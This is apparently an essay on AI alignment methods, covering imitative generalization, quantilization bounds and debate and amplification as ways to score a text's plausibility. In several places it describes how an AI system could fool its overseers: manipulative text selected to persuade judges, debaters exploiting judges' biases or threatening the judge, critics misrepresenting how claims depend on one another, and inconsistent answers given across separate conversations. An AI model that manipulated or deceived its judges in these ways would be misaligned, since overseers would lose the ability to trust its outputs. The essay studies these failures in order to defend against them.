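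Barnes hopes that notes on the network's parts, such as its ear detectors, would let people make equally good predictions without taking the network on trust. She described this as "sort of doable, but it's very confusing", and said nobody had a version of the method that seemed likely to work. If it worked, the two versions of z would fit D equally well, so the choice would again depend on the plausibility score, where even a small advantage would decide it. The data can expose a wrong label in the network only if people rely on that label when they make their predictions.

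### Drawing candidates from people

If the method relies this heavily on plausibility ratings, the source of the candidates matters. Christiano suggested having people guide the search by writing hypotheses or suggesting changes to the current z, and training a model to imitate them. Barnes told Filan that people could demonstrate changes that make a hypothesis more plausible and changes that make it fit the data better.

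Both proposed this mainly to make the search feasible, since a model of what people would write gives a much smaller space to search than all possible long strings. Christiano hoped that such a model would be fairly easy to learn, and that its space would be easier to search than the space of neural networks.

The idea might also keep z truthful, since people rarely write text that manipulates almost every reader. But this depends on how the search uses the model. Christiano's version searches the model's latent space, a compact set of numbers from which the model generates text. Typical settings of those numbers should produce typical human text, but a search for the highest score can move to extreme settings, where the output may be unlike anything a person would have written. Drawing texts at random from the model and comparing them is safer.

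Imitating people also limits how far an AI can surpass them. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner (2021) thinks an AI that imitated human reasoning would do fairly well against Goodhart's law, partly because it would use human judgment to avoid extremes. But he worries that making it faster and more capable than people may also make it less human in the respects that matter. The worry applies to imitative generalization too, because the method has to compete with a network trained directly on D.

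Barnes also told Filan that the search should produce the best distribution over hypotheses, rather than a single best hypothesis. In Bayesian terms, each hypothesis gets a weight proportional to the exponential of its total score.

Using the whole distribution over hypotheses helps when the judge's mistakes are moderate. If a million hypotheses deserve the same score and the judge overrates one of them by 10 nats, a search for the single best hypothesis always picks the overrated one. In the distribution, that hypothesis has about 22,000 times the weight of any other, but there are almost a million others, so it gets only 2.2% of the total. People who took the whole distribution into account would hardly be misled. If the judge overrated it by 20 nats, it would get 99.8% of the total.

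The example assumed that all the hypotheses fit D equally well. With 10,000 known questions, a hypothesis that fits better by 0.001 nats per question also gets 22,000 times the weight, so a large D will usually concentrate the distribution on a few hypotheses. Bayesian learning should do this, but it leaves fewer alternatives to dilute an overrated hypothesis. Also, z would have to describe the distribution in some form, and a judge could overrate a persuasive description just as they could overrate a persuasive theory.

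### Quantilization

A quantilizer deliberately stops short of maximizing its score. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) defines a q-quantilizer as a system that ranks the options in some base distribution by their expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.01 it picks from the top 1%. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes the danger of maximizing a goal that leaves out something the system's operators care about, as when a system tries to win money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash.

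For background text, the base distribution could be a model of what people write. Let p(z) be the probability that this model produces the text z. The quantilizer picks z with probability

$$p_q(z) = \begin{cases} p(z)/q & \text{if } z \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

which is never more than p(z)/q. Adding up over B, the set of all manipulative texts, gives

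$$P_q(B) \le \frac{P(B)}{q}$$

If one text in a million is manipulative, a random pick from the top 1% is manipulative with probability at most 0.000001/0.01, or 1 in 10,000. This bound holds for any score, even one that ranks every manipulative text above every honest one by a wide margin. By the same reasoning, when we pick at random from the top fraction q, any harm that the score leaves out is, on average, at most 1/q times as large as in the base distribution.

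If no text may become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, no method can get a higher average score than a quantilizer, because a quantilizer makes the highest-scoring texts the full 1/q times as likely.

Taking the best of N random candidates gives a similar guarantee, since the winner is manipulative with probability at most N × P(B). The best of 100 is therefore about as safe as a random pick from the top 1%. But best-of-N selection gets riskier as the overseers add candidates, whereas a quantilizer with a fixed q keeps the same guarantee however large the pool is.

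A quantilizer's pick scores lower on average than the best candidate, but the difference can be quite small. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on selecting the best of several AI outputs, uses the standard result that the best of N draws from a normal distribution averages at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Squaring the number of candidates therefore raises this limit by only 41%. If scores are normal, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 for the best of a million. It loses a little under half of the gain, but it makes each text at most 100 times as likely as before, instead of up to a million times.

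### Where the bound runs out

The bound is useful only if q is much larger than the share of bad texts. If one text in a million is manipulative, picking from the top billionth gives a bound of 1,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

Fitting D may easily require a text from the top billionth of human guesses. Suppose predictions are poor unless z has the right values for three quantities, and human guesses spread evenly over 1,000 possible values for each. Only one text in a billion (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000) has all three right. Picking from the top 1% narrows the field by a factor of 100, about as much as seven yes-or-no answers would. That is a very small part of what the method is supposed to learn from billions of examples.

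Splitting up the search may help if the overseers can test each quantity separately. They can then run three searches that each pick from the top thousandth. Suppose one candidate statement in a million is manipulative. Each search then has at most a one in 1,000 chance of picking a manipulative statement, and the chance that any of the three does so is at most 0.3%, because the risks add instead of multiplying. Splitting the search would not protect against statements that mislead only in combination.

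Repeatedly revising one text loosens the bound on risk. If a program proposes changes and keeps one from the top tenth in each round, the bound grows tenfold every round, so after six rounds a one-in-a-million risk has no useful bound left. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for choosing them, so the main obstacle in such problems is the amount of selection a long sequence allows, not computing time.

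The overseers would also need to know how common bad texts are. If they examined a random sample of m texts and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95% confident that the true share of bad texts was below 3/m. To show that the share was below one in a million, they would therefore need to examine around three million texts without finding a bad one, using reviewers who could recognize skillful manipulation.

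Ordinary human error is a bigger problem than rare manipulation. Suppose 5% of the texts that people write on a subject contain the same misconception. The bound on the probability of drawing it from the top 1% is then 5, which again rules nothing out, and if readers share the misconception, the search may well favour it. Steiner points out more generally that mild optimization guarantees little about bad things already in the distribution.

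Carey argues for an assumption that would rule this out: a teacher may forget to penalize some unusual failures, but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. This is reasonable for physical tasks. Someone who keeps dropping plates while demonstrating how to wash up will probably remember to penalize dropping them. It is much less reasonable for beliefs, because people who hold a misconception will include it in the texts they propose and approve of it in the texts they judge.

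Quantilization therefore works best against strange texts that few people would write, when the search doesn't need to be very strong. LessWrong's reference page, *Quantilization*, calls it more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Selecting for data fit alone

The quantilizer bound assumes the worst case for whatever score the search uses. The data-fit term in Christiano's objective is probably more trustworthy than the other term, because its errors are easier to control.

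Some texts will fit D better than they deserve by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how much. Suppose people never give the recorded answer a probability below 0.01, so that each question contributes between −4.6 and 0 nats. Let the search compare N texts on n independent questions. With 99% probability, no text's average fit on D exceeds its average fit on new questions of the same kind by more than

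$$\varepsilon = 4.6\sqrt{\frac{\ln(100N)}{2n}}$$

For a million texts and 10,000 questions, this limit is 0.14 nats per question. Comparing a million times as many texts raises it only to 0.18, because the limit depends on N only through its logarithm. With a billion questions, N could include every possible 1,000-word text from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the limit would be about 0.011 nats. So with enough data, even an exhaustive search couldn't find a short text that fits D well and fails on similar questions. Collecting more ratings gives no such guarantee for plausibility, because a mistake that most people share can remain however many ratings there are.

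The bound assumes that the predictions come from real people, and a search that relies on f might find text that scores well because of f's mistakes. But the overseers can check for this by giving z to people and asking them questions with known answers that the search didn't use. They have no equivalent check on plausibility, because finding out whether a plausible claim about D\* is true is the original problem.

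Selecting text for its fit to the data can still favour a false one. Barnes told Filan that when training data contain mistakes or quirks, training will favour a model that reasons about how the data came about over one that honestly describes the world, because only the first matches the mistaken answers. The same could happen with text. Suppose a health registry has recorded 100 of 10,000 answers wrongly, always in the same way. People given an accurate text might assign each wrong answer a probability of 0.01, while a text that presents the registry's errors as facts might raise it to 0.9. The false text would gain about 450 nats of log-likelihood on those answers. A text that correctly described the registry's mistake would fit them equally well, so people could still choose it if they found it at least as plausible.

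These differences suggest a design that neither Christiano nor Barnes seems to have proposed in this form. It would draw candidate texts at random from a model of what people write and rank them by data fit alone. People's sense of what is plausible would affect which texts the model produces, much as it does in Zhang and colleagues' system, but a judge's opinion of a text would not affect its rank.

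If manipulative texts fit D no better than others, selecting for fit to D wouldn't make them more common. If one text in a million is manipulative, an average of one in a million selected texts would be too, even in the top billionth, where the quantilizer bound gives no guarantee. The same is true of claims that affect only target questions. If 30% of human-written texts say that the vaccine protects for life, about 30% of the texts that fit D best will say so too, whereas a search for high plausibility would choose that claim every time. Overseers could also draw several of the best-fitting texts and compare the answers people give with each. If the answers for the eighth year differed, overseers would know that D hadn't settled the question.

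An obvious weakness of the design is that someone has to find texts that fit the data. If one draft in a billion fits, the search would need about a billion drafts for each success, and a z containing ten quantities like those in the earlier example would need 10³⁰. Human-guided revision could reduce that number enormously, but only if each change improves the fit enough for people to notice. The design also wouldn't correct a misconception that nearly everyone shares. If 95% of human-written texts were wrong about the vaccine, about 95% of the selected texts would be wrong too, and comparing a handful of them would probably reveal no disagreement.

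## The case that amplification or debate can score the text reliably

When a claim affects only target questions, the plausibility score is the only check on whether it is true. Amplification and debate both put more thought into that score than one unaided reader can, and debate also gives the debaters a reason to look for what the reader missed.

### A critic with something to gain

Barnes described to Filan how debate would score a candidate z. One debater, the critic, argues that some part of the text is unreasonable and should lower the prior, while an opponent defends the text. The critic earns reward for lowering the score. A text can score highly only if an able critic finds nothing in it that would change the judge's mind.

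In the economics text, the false sentence about interest rates above 12% received almost none of its 5-nat penalty because so few readers noticed the problem. A critic can show the sentence to every reader and explain what is wrong with it. If 18 readers in 20 accept the explanation, the average penalty rises to 4.5 nats, and the judging error falls from 4.75 nats to 0.5.

This case depends on the critic having an advantage when the text is false. The central claim of Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018) is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, they hope each debater's best strategy will be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They also say that only experiments can establish whether the claim holds in a given setting. By 2024, experiments with judges had produced mixed results, according to the survey of earlier work in *Training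 Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

A critic who sometimes fails would still help. If one text in 10,000 is manipulative, as in the earlier example, and the critic exposes 99% of these texts, only one in a million gets through. The overseers can then search 10,000 candidates with a 1% chance of including an unexposed manipulative text, the same risk they previously ran with 100. In a search of a million, the chance rises to 63%. A critic with a fixed failure rate therefore only raises the number of candidates the overseers can search before a manipulative text is likely to get through.

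However, the critic might improve along with the search. Irving and colleagues propose self-play, in which a model trains against a copy of itself, so that each side faces a harder opponent as the other improves.

### Halving the text

The judge can't read a whole library, so the debaters need a way to settle a dispute about the total score by examining a small part of z. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, sketched one in a discussion with Geoffrey Irving that appears in Evan Hubinger's post *Learning the smooth prior*. It relies on a basic rule of probability. If z₁ is the first half of the text and z₂ the second, then

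$$P(z) = P(z_1) \times P(z_2 \mid z_1)$$

In Shah's example, the two sides begin with these estimates:

| | Side A | Side B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole text | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁴ |
| First half | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Second half, given the first | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Side A is the critic because it gives the text the lower probability. Its plausibility score is −69.1 nats and the other side's is −55.3, a difference of 13.8 nats. The two sides agree about the first half of the text, so they must disagree about the second. They split the second half in two, state a probability for each part, and continue with whichever part they disagree about until they reach a single sentence. Shah's example is "a husky is a type of dog". Side A gives it a probability of 0.99, arguing that the sentence has that probability by itself and that nothing else in z materially changes it.

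The procedure takes few steps even for a very long text. Ten halvings reduce 1,000 sentences to one, and 30 reduce a billion to one. If the debaters give different totals, they must also give different figures for at least one of the halves, so they can't hide the disagreement. Irving and colleagues worried that debate follows one line of evidence when a question may depend on many. They thought debate would work perfectly if the separate considerations combined by a simple operation such as addition. The plausibility score does combine this way, as the sum of the log probabilities of the parts.

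Shah did not expect the judge to decide the last sentence at a glance. Its probability depends on everything else in z, so at that point an ordinary debate begins, in which both sides can quote any passage that bears on the sentence. (Irving replied that nobody knew what such a debate would look like, and that the protocol seemed to assume a judge could work out the score from one or two statements at a time.)

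The method should work best on falsehoods concentrated in one place. If a single sentence accounts for all 13.8 nats, one debater gives it a probability of 0.99 and the other about one in a million, and most judges could tell which is right. If the same 13.8 nats are spread evenly over 1,024 sentences, the debaters end up at a sentence where one says 0.99 and the other 0.977, and hardly anyone could tell which is right. A text that is slightly overconfident throughout may therefore survive a critic who would easily catch one outright falsehood.

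### The same score from amplification

Under amplification, a person estimating P(z) splits the text z into halves, z₁ and z₂, asks one AI assistant for P(z₁) and another for P(z₂ | z₁), and multiplies the answers. Each assistant splits its half the same way, and so on down to single sentences. For a text of 1,024 sentences, amplification requires 1,024 judgments about individual sentences, while a debate follows one branch of this tree of splits through ten rounds to one sentence.

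Irving and colleagues consider the two methods roughly equivalent, and came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. The important difference for z is who chooses the questions. In ordinary amplification, a person (or a model imitating one) thinks of the subquestions. A person can easily split a text in half, but at the last step may not know what to ask to reveal why a sentence is implausible. In debate, a critic can find that question even if no person would have thought of it. Irving and colleagues suggest giving amplification the same advantage by training the model that asks the subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

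On the other hand, nobody in ordinary amplification is rewarded for moving the estimate up or down. Barnes thought that if AI systems could find arguments that people wrongly consider convincing, debate would certainly suffer, but amplification might escape by luck. She expected the method people eventually use to look more like amplification. She studied debate because it is easier to test with people, and she thought any winning strategy for a dishonest debater would correspond to a possible failure of amplification.

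### One false sentence under attack

Suppose the false sentence in the economics text is "Above 12%, higher interest rates raise investment." The debaters find it after halving the text about ten times, or the critic cites it straight away.

The defender can exploit the ambiguity of "investment", which may mean companies' spending on buildings and machines or people's purchases of bonds. High interest rates do attract money into bonds, so a judge who is thinking of bonds will find the sentence reasonable. But someone who later uses z to predict whether companies will build factories at 15% interest will take "investment" to mean spending on buildings and machines.

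Barnes saw this tactic when people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. In a problem about icebergs melting in water, a debater used "the iceberg" to include an air bubble inside the ice in one part of the argument and to exclude it in another. A judge who saw only one part at a time could not notice the switch.

Cross-examination is meant to stop a debater from changing its answers to suit the argument. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the rule, which came out of research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. A debater may question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a statement, before anyone challenged that statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't use it to work out which answer would be convenient. Irving would extend the rule to z itself, imagining z as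 a model that produces statements on request, so that a debater can ask it separately what a husky is and what counts as fluffy.

In the economics case, the critic asks the copy whether "investment" includes buying bonds.

- If the copy says yes, the sentence is about bonds as well as factories, and people have no reason to use it for predictions about factories alone.
- If the copy says no, the defender has to defend the claim about factories.
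- If the copy answers at random, the critic asks several more copies and quotes the contradiction.

Suppose the answer is no. The critic then points out that, by this account, a company that won't build a factory when a loan costs 13% will build the same factory, with the same expected sales, when the loan costs 15%. A judge who has never studied economics can see that this needs an explanation. The defender may offer one, perhaps about inflation, and the critic can attack it. If the defender runs out of good replies, the judge applies the 5-nat penalty that most unaided readers would have missed.

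The defender might also try to change the subject by claiming that the critic's argument contains a mistake. Barnes found that free-form debates failed in this way, because a judge who doesn't understand the subject can't tell which alleged mistake to pursue. Her solution was to let the debaters choose, with a small deduction from their score for each choice. If each choice loses a debater 0.1 points and exposing a mistake gains 5, a critic who makes ten choices and exposes a real mistake gains 4 points overall. A debater who keeps choosing to attack a sound argument never recovers the lost points.

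The critic has to know what is wrong with the sentence and be able to explain it. Barnes told Filan that debate works badly for knowledge of the form "this rule of thumb has worked on all the data I've seen", because no judge can check all the data. A critic that distrusts the sentence only because of a pattern it absorbed in training may therefore have nothing to show the judge. Imitative generalization was supposed to fill this gap by writing such knowledge into z, so relying on debate to score z is somewhat circular.

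### Claims that only target questions use

The vaccine example is harder than the economics one because "protection lasts for life" fits the recorded answers as well as the truth does and contains nothing absurd for a critic to expose. The critic can still argue, as Christiano does, that a passage that matters only for target questions makes z needlessly complex.

The critic proposes deleting "for life" and points out that people would predict every recorded answer just as well without it. If the judge thinks a vaccine that protects for four years has an even chance of protecting for life, the extra claim lowers the text's log prior by 0.7 nats without improving the predictions. A judge prone to the conjunction fallacy might still prefer the longer claim. The critic can make this mistake rarer through its choice of wording, such as asking about numbers of people instead of percentages, but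 the defender can choose the less helpful wording.

Christiano made the argument in reply to a more technical worry about the assistants that help people use z, which are themselves trained models. If they are trained on known questions and then have to consult unfamiliar passages for target questions, the method again relies on a neural network's generalization. Christiano answered that scoring z gives the models an incentive to consult every passage somewhere in the tree of subquestions, so the passages that matter for target questions would already have come up in training. He added that he had become less optimistic about a z too large for people to study in detail.

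### What the theorems establish

The mathematical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If one debater offers a statement x about a question q and the other replies with y, the first debater can win whenever

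$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In words, there is a statement that the judge accepts for all replies the opponent could make. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" and lets the judge settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues showed that with polynomially many turns, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one proposed answer is limited to the class NP, which most researchers believe is much smaller.

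One of their examples closely resembles Shah's protocol. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. They then repeat the process on that half. After 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

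The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who always applies the rule correctly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for unlimited computing power on the honest side. In their protocols the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the opponent has no limit. They treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that the debaters can predict and the judge can consult. In the version with cross-examination, one debater writes out an entire argument, the other points to a step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step alone. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. Competition is important here, because the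 classic theorems about checking the work of a single untrusted prover fail once the work depends on a black box. (*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops single-prover protocols for computations of this kind.)

Their protocol for uncertain judgments fits plausibility scores particularly well, because the debaters argue over stated probabilities. In their example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out, stating a probability of 3/4 that a human would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent challenges that probability, human raters judge the study, and the first model wins if close to three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

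The theorem guarantees that the result of the debate matches what people would conclude if they checked every step. This improves on what they conclude from skimming, but the result need not match what the evidence warrants. In the example, if 95% of raters share a misconception about the vaccine, a debater who states a probability of 0.95 wins the challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that gives wrong answers to some questions. They also require that a person with enough time could have checked the full written argument, so the theorem doesn't cover a z whose plausibility depends on reasoning no person could follow.

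For uncertain judgments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also require the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which looks awkward for long texts. This means that if every human judgment shifts in probability by at most ε, the probability of the final verdict shifts by less than Kε. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², and the protocol saves little work unless K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. A plausibility score adds up contributions from every sentence in z, so small shifts accumulate over the whole text, as they did when 1,024 sentences were each slightly overrated. K would therefore probably be large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol has the judge draw about 20 million samples of human opinion to settle a single challenge, though a computer-checked version uses different constants. The theorem describes how the number of samples grows with the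 length of the argument, and that number can be enormous even if it stays constant.

### A slightly higher bar

Christiano thought that producing a sensible prior, as well as correct answers, was only a small extra requirement for debate, because a debate that answers ordinary questions well already has to judge how likely things are in advance. He granted that scoring z is a particularly hard case of this.

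The addition may be larger than he suggests, because the judge has to rate z as it would have looked before anyone saw D. Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 100 and D favours it by a factor of 100, so the final odds should be even. If the defender uses evidence from D to support the claim in the plausibility debate, that evidence counts in both the plausibility score and the data-fit term. The final odds become 100 to 1, and the text scores 4.6 nats too high. The critic can object if the defender cites D openly, but objecting is harder if the judge already knows some of the recorded answers and finds the claim plausible for that reason.

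### Debaters who work on the judge

In debate, training optimizes the debaters' arguments to the judge as well as the text being judged. Filan described this to Barnes as a case of Goodhart's law, and she agreed that it was a real problem. Irving and colleagues admit that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead of making them compete, but thought that would be worse. Nobody can define honesty for the training program in advance, so both debaters could be rewarded for telling consistent lies.

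The main protection is that both debaters are equally capable, since they can be copies of one model. The critic of a false text can use any trick its defender can, and also has the facts on its side. Barnes thought this was close to the best protection possible. She saw little prospect for any method that relies on human judgment if people don't favour the truth even slightly when two equal opponents debate.

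Some weaknesses in the judge do favour one side. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. A search for plausible text will tend to find claims that judges are inclined to believe, so the critic of a false text will often start at a disadvantage. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to judges who do well on independent tests, and identifying the kinds of question that people can't judge reliably. A majority vote wouldn't help with a false belief that most judges share.

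Barnes also worried that a debater might persuade the judge to abandon the rules, after which none of the other protections would work. She and Hubinger had imagined a debater who stops discussing the question and threatens the judge with horrible suffering unless the judge chooses its answer. In American policy debate, Barnes said, teams sometimes make a milder appeal, arguing that the judge has a moral duty to vote for them whatever the facts. She recalled one team arguing that its win would benefit students by making policy debate more fun. A rule against all such appeals would be hard to write, because the judge sometimes needs to hear about the consequences of accepting an answer.

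Barnes replied to the worry that debaters can make only short statements, and that checks should stop dubious persuasion from reaching the judge. These might include monitors who look for anything suspicious, bans on certain kinds of rhetoric, and a separate debate about whether a statement used a dubious persuasive technique. She also suggested mild optimization, so that training stops short of the most persuasive arguments it could find. Irving and colleagues also rely on short statements. They think one short sentence is unlikely to take control of a person's judgment, and that if an attempt needs several sentences, the opponent has time to point it out and win. Barnes said that she and her colleagues had not thought much about judges who abandon the rules, and had mostly assumed that judges would follow instructions.

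Short statements also have a drawback. The critic of the economics text needed only a couple of sentences to show what was odd about the factory, but a subtler falsehood may take pages to explain. The debaters must then break the explanation into many small steps. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. They expect real people to make more mistakes under those conditions, although in theory the judge can still reach the right verdict.

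## The case that checking parts cannot establish the plausibility of the whole

Amplification and debate both score a long text by breaking it into pieces that a person can judge. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, doubted that these judgments would yield a probability for the whole text. He explained why in notes he wrote at DeepMind in January 2021, which make up most of Evan Hubinger's post *Learning the smooth prior*.

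If a text contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the text's plausibility score is −10.05 nats. If the statements are instead 1,000 paraphrases of one statement that is 99% likely to be true, the probability is about 0.99 and the score is −0.01. People who rated the statements one at a time would give the two texts identical ratings. To tell the texts apart, someone has to work out how the truth of each statement affects the probability that the others are true.

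### From huskies to tomatoes

Irving illustrated the difficulty with a series of sentences that runs roughly like this:

1. A husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf.
2. A husky is a large, fluffy dog that closely resembles a wolf.
3. A husky is a big, fluffy dog that closely resembles a wolf.
4. A husky is a big, fluffy dog and a near relative of the wolf.
5. (Many more sentences, each slightly different from the one before.)
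6. Tomatoes are usually red.

For the sake of argument, he gave each sentence a probability of 0.9. The probability that any selection from the first four is all true is also about 0.9, because those sentences tend to be true or false together. Adding the tomato sentence lowers the probability to about 0.81, because huskies and tomatoes are unrelated.

If z contained only the husky sentences and the tomato sentence, people could count each group as one statement and multiply their probabilities. The sentences in the middle prevent this, because nobody can say where the husky group stops. Neural networks represent sentences as points in a continuous space, and small steps from one point to another should produce a series in which each sentence says almost the same thing as the next, even though the first and last are unrelated. The series also rules out the assumption that each statement depends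 on only a few others, since a network can produce any number of near-copies of a sentence.

Irving expected z to be a network of this sort rather than a document, so the text to be scored would include everything the network could output. If it could output both a statement and its negation, the probability that all its statements are true would be zero. He therefore wanted to attach probabilities to the statements, which makes the total even harder to define.

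Small errors in judging dependence add up quickly. Suppose the series has 1,000 sentences, and each is 99.99% likely to be true given the ones before it. The whole series is then about 81% likely. Hardly anyone could distinguish 99.99% from 99.9%, but a person who answers 99.9% at each step arrives at 33%. In a series of 10,000 sentences between the same two ends, each step is ten times smaller, and answering 99.9% each time makes the score about 9.9 nats too low.

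### The n-way assumption

Irving thought people judge whole books and theories by framing the matter in a few statements and thinking through how they connect. He hoped a scoring procedure could do something similar. His n-way assumption is that, for some fixed n, one can compute P(z) from the probabilities of all groups of n statements. He said he didn't know how the computation would work.

The assumption does hold for some mathematical objects. In a Wiener process, the standard model of a randomly drifting particle, the joint probabilities for pairs of moments determine the probability distribution of the whole path. The same is true of all Gaussian processes, a large and useful family, so an n of 2 is enough for them.

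In general, checking the parts of a set of statements doesn't establish how probable the whole set is. Suppose a fair four-sided die is rolled, and A is "the result is 1 or 2", B is "the result is 1 or 3" and C is "the result is 2 or 3". Any two of these are true together with probability 1/4, but all three are never true together. If C is instead "the result is 1", any two are still true together with probability 1/4, but so are all three. Someone who knew only the probabilities of the pairs couldn't tell whether the whole set had probability 0 or 1/4.

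The two versions of C in this example have different probabilities, 1/2 and 1/4, so someone who also knew how likely each statement was by itself could tell the two cases apart. A cleaner example uses three bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one case the bits are independent, and in the other the third bit is 1 exactly when the first two differ.

| | Independent bits | Third bit depends on the other two |
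| --- | --- | --- |
| A given bit is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two given bits are both 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All three bits are 1 | 1/8 | 0 |

Each bit and each pair of bits behaves the same way in both cases, and only the full set differs. (The events A, B and C on the die already have this structure, so the die example only needs a better case to compare them with.) Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we take ten independent bits and choose an eleventh so that the number of 1s is always even. Any ten of the eleven behave like independent coin flips, but the eleven can never all be 1, because eleven is odd. A similar set can be built for any other fixed group size n.

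A text whose statements are each nearly certain has the same problem. Suppose there is a 9% chance that all 1,000 statements in a text are true, a 1% chance that exactly ten are false, and a 90% chance that exactly eleven are false, with the false ones chosen at random. Each statement is then 99% likely to be true and each pair 98.01% likely, exactly as if the statements were independent. But the whole text is 9% likely to be true, compared with 0.004% under independence, a difference of 7.6 nats in log-probability. Another distribution gives every statement and every pair the same probabilities but makes it certain that at least one statement is false.

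### How a critic or a search could use the gap

A dishonest critic can lower a good text's score by making its statements look independent. Suppose an accurate text states a theory that is 99% likely to be true and gives 500 examples that follow from it. It should score about −0.01. If the critic persuades the judge that the examples are 500 separate claims, each 99% likely, the score falls to −5.0, as large a penalty as the false sentence about interest rates deserved. Irving compared this to lying with statistics.

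The opposite mistake would raise a text's score, so a search for high scores would favor texts that cause it. A text might present 100 independent guesses, each 90% likely, as elaborations of a single idea. A judge who treats them as one statement gives the text a log probability of −0.1 instead of −10.5. Readers prone to the conjunction fallacy may make this mistake even when the guesses are not presented as a single idea.

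Irving called another strategy lying via normalization. Normalization means ensuring that the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1, as they must. He imagined a closed loop of statements, each resembling its neighbours, that is too long for any one debate to cover. A dishonest debater claims that whichever stretch is under discussion is highly probable. Each claim sounds reasonable, and only someone who added up all the probabilities would find that the claims can't all be right.

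For example, suppose an event will happen in exactly one of the next 100 years, and z gives a probability of 5% for whichever year someone asks about. The probabilities for all 100 years add up to 500%, when they should add up to 100%. But a judge who hears a debate about one decade gets a total of 50%, which is possible.

Irving thought that imitative generalization, if it worked, would have to catch this lie, because scoring z as a whole requires an estimate of the total probability. The overseers could sample years at random and find that the average probability is 5% when it should be 1%. Sampling works much less well when the exaggeration is concentrated in a few possibilities. If there are a million possibilities and z gives 10% to each of 50 of them and almost nothing to the rest, the total is again 500%, but a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of including any of the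 50.

A more realistic case comes from the economist Tyler Cowen. Supply is elastic if producers respond strongly to changes in price, and inelastic if they don't. By Cowen's account, as Irving summarized it, government stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it is inelastic. (Irving did not vouch for the economics.) An AI system could recommend stimulus in one conversation and a higher minimum wage in another, each time giving the answer about supply that suited its recommendation. Nobody would notice the contradiction if the recommendations were debated separately. If both came up in the same debate, a critic could use cross-examination to return to the point where the arguments separated and ask whether supply is elastic.

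Suppose one recommendation is right only if supply is elastic, and another only if it is inelastic. A judge who thinks the two cases are equally likely might reasonably give each recommendation a 50% chance of being right. Treating the recommendations as independent gives a 25% chance that both are right, but the true chance is zero.

The case also suggests how to choose which statements to examine together. Once someone specifies whether supply is elastic, the two recommendations no longer have any hidden connection, just as a drifting particle's morning path is irrelevant to its afternoon path once its position at noon is known. Irving hoped that a procedure could look for such linking statements. But they are hard to find, because a text of 10,000 statements contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, and nothing marks the few that matter.

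### Whether some slack would be enough

Rohin Shah was less worried, because his halving protocol ends in an ordinary debate about one sentence. He suggested that if that debate were impossible, ordinary debate about ordinary questions would be impossible too. Irving replied that even if one question has no debate that humans can check, other questions may have one. Neither of them could describe the final debate, which Irving took as some evidence that it may not exist, or at least that finding it would take work.

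Shah then asked whether the n-way assumption would survive a very intelligent opponent. It is probably only an approximation, he argued, and as AI systems explore a larger space of arguments, they will eventually find deceptive ones that exploit the places where it fails. He saw three ways out:

- Show that there are no such arguments, either because the assumption is true after all or because the rules can block arguments that misuse it.
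- Show that they do no harm, perhaps because a slightly wrong prior doesn't matter in practice.
- Increase n as the systems become more intelligent, so that they are always very unlikely to find one.

Irving chose a softened version of the first, and added the possibility that imitative generalization doesn't work. He did not accept that a sufficiently intelligent opponent must find a flaw in any slightly false assumption. It may be enough to allow some slack, and the amount needed doesn't have to grow without limit as the opponent gets smarter.

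His example was floating-point arithmetic, in which computers calculate with rounded numbers. An algorithm is backward stable if the answer it computes is always the exact answer to a problem very close to the one it was given. Once mathematicians have proved that an algorithm is backward stable, no opponent can find an input for which it isn't. Irving conceded that the overseers would first need to understand how the n-way assumption fails to know how much slack to leave. Shah agreed.

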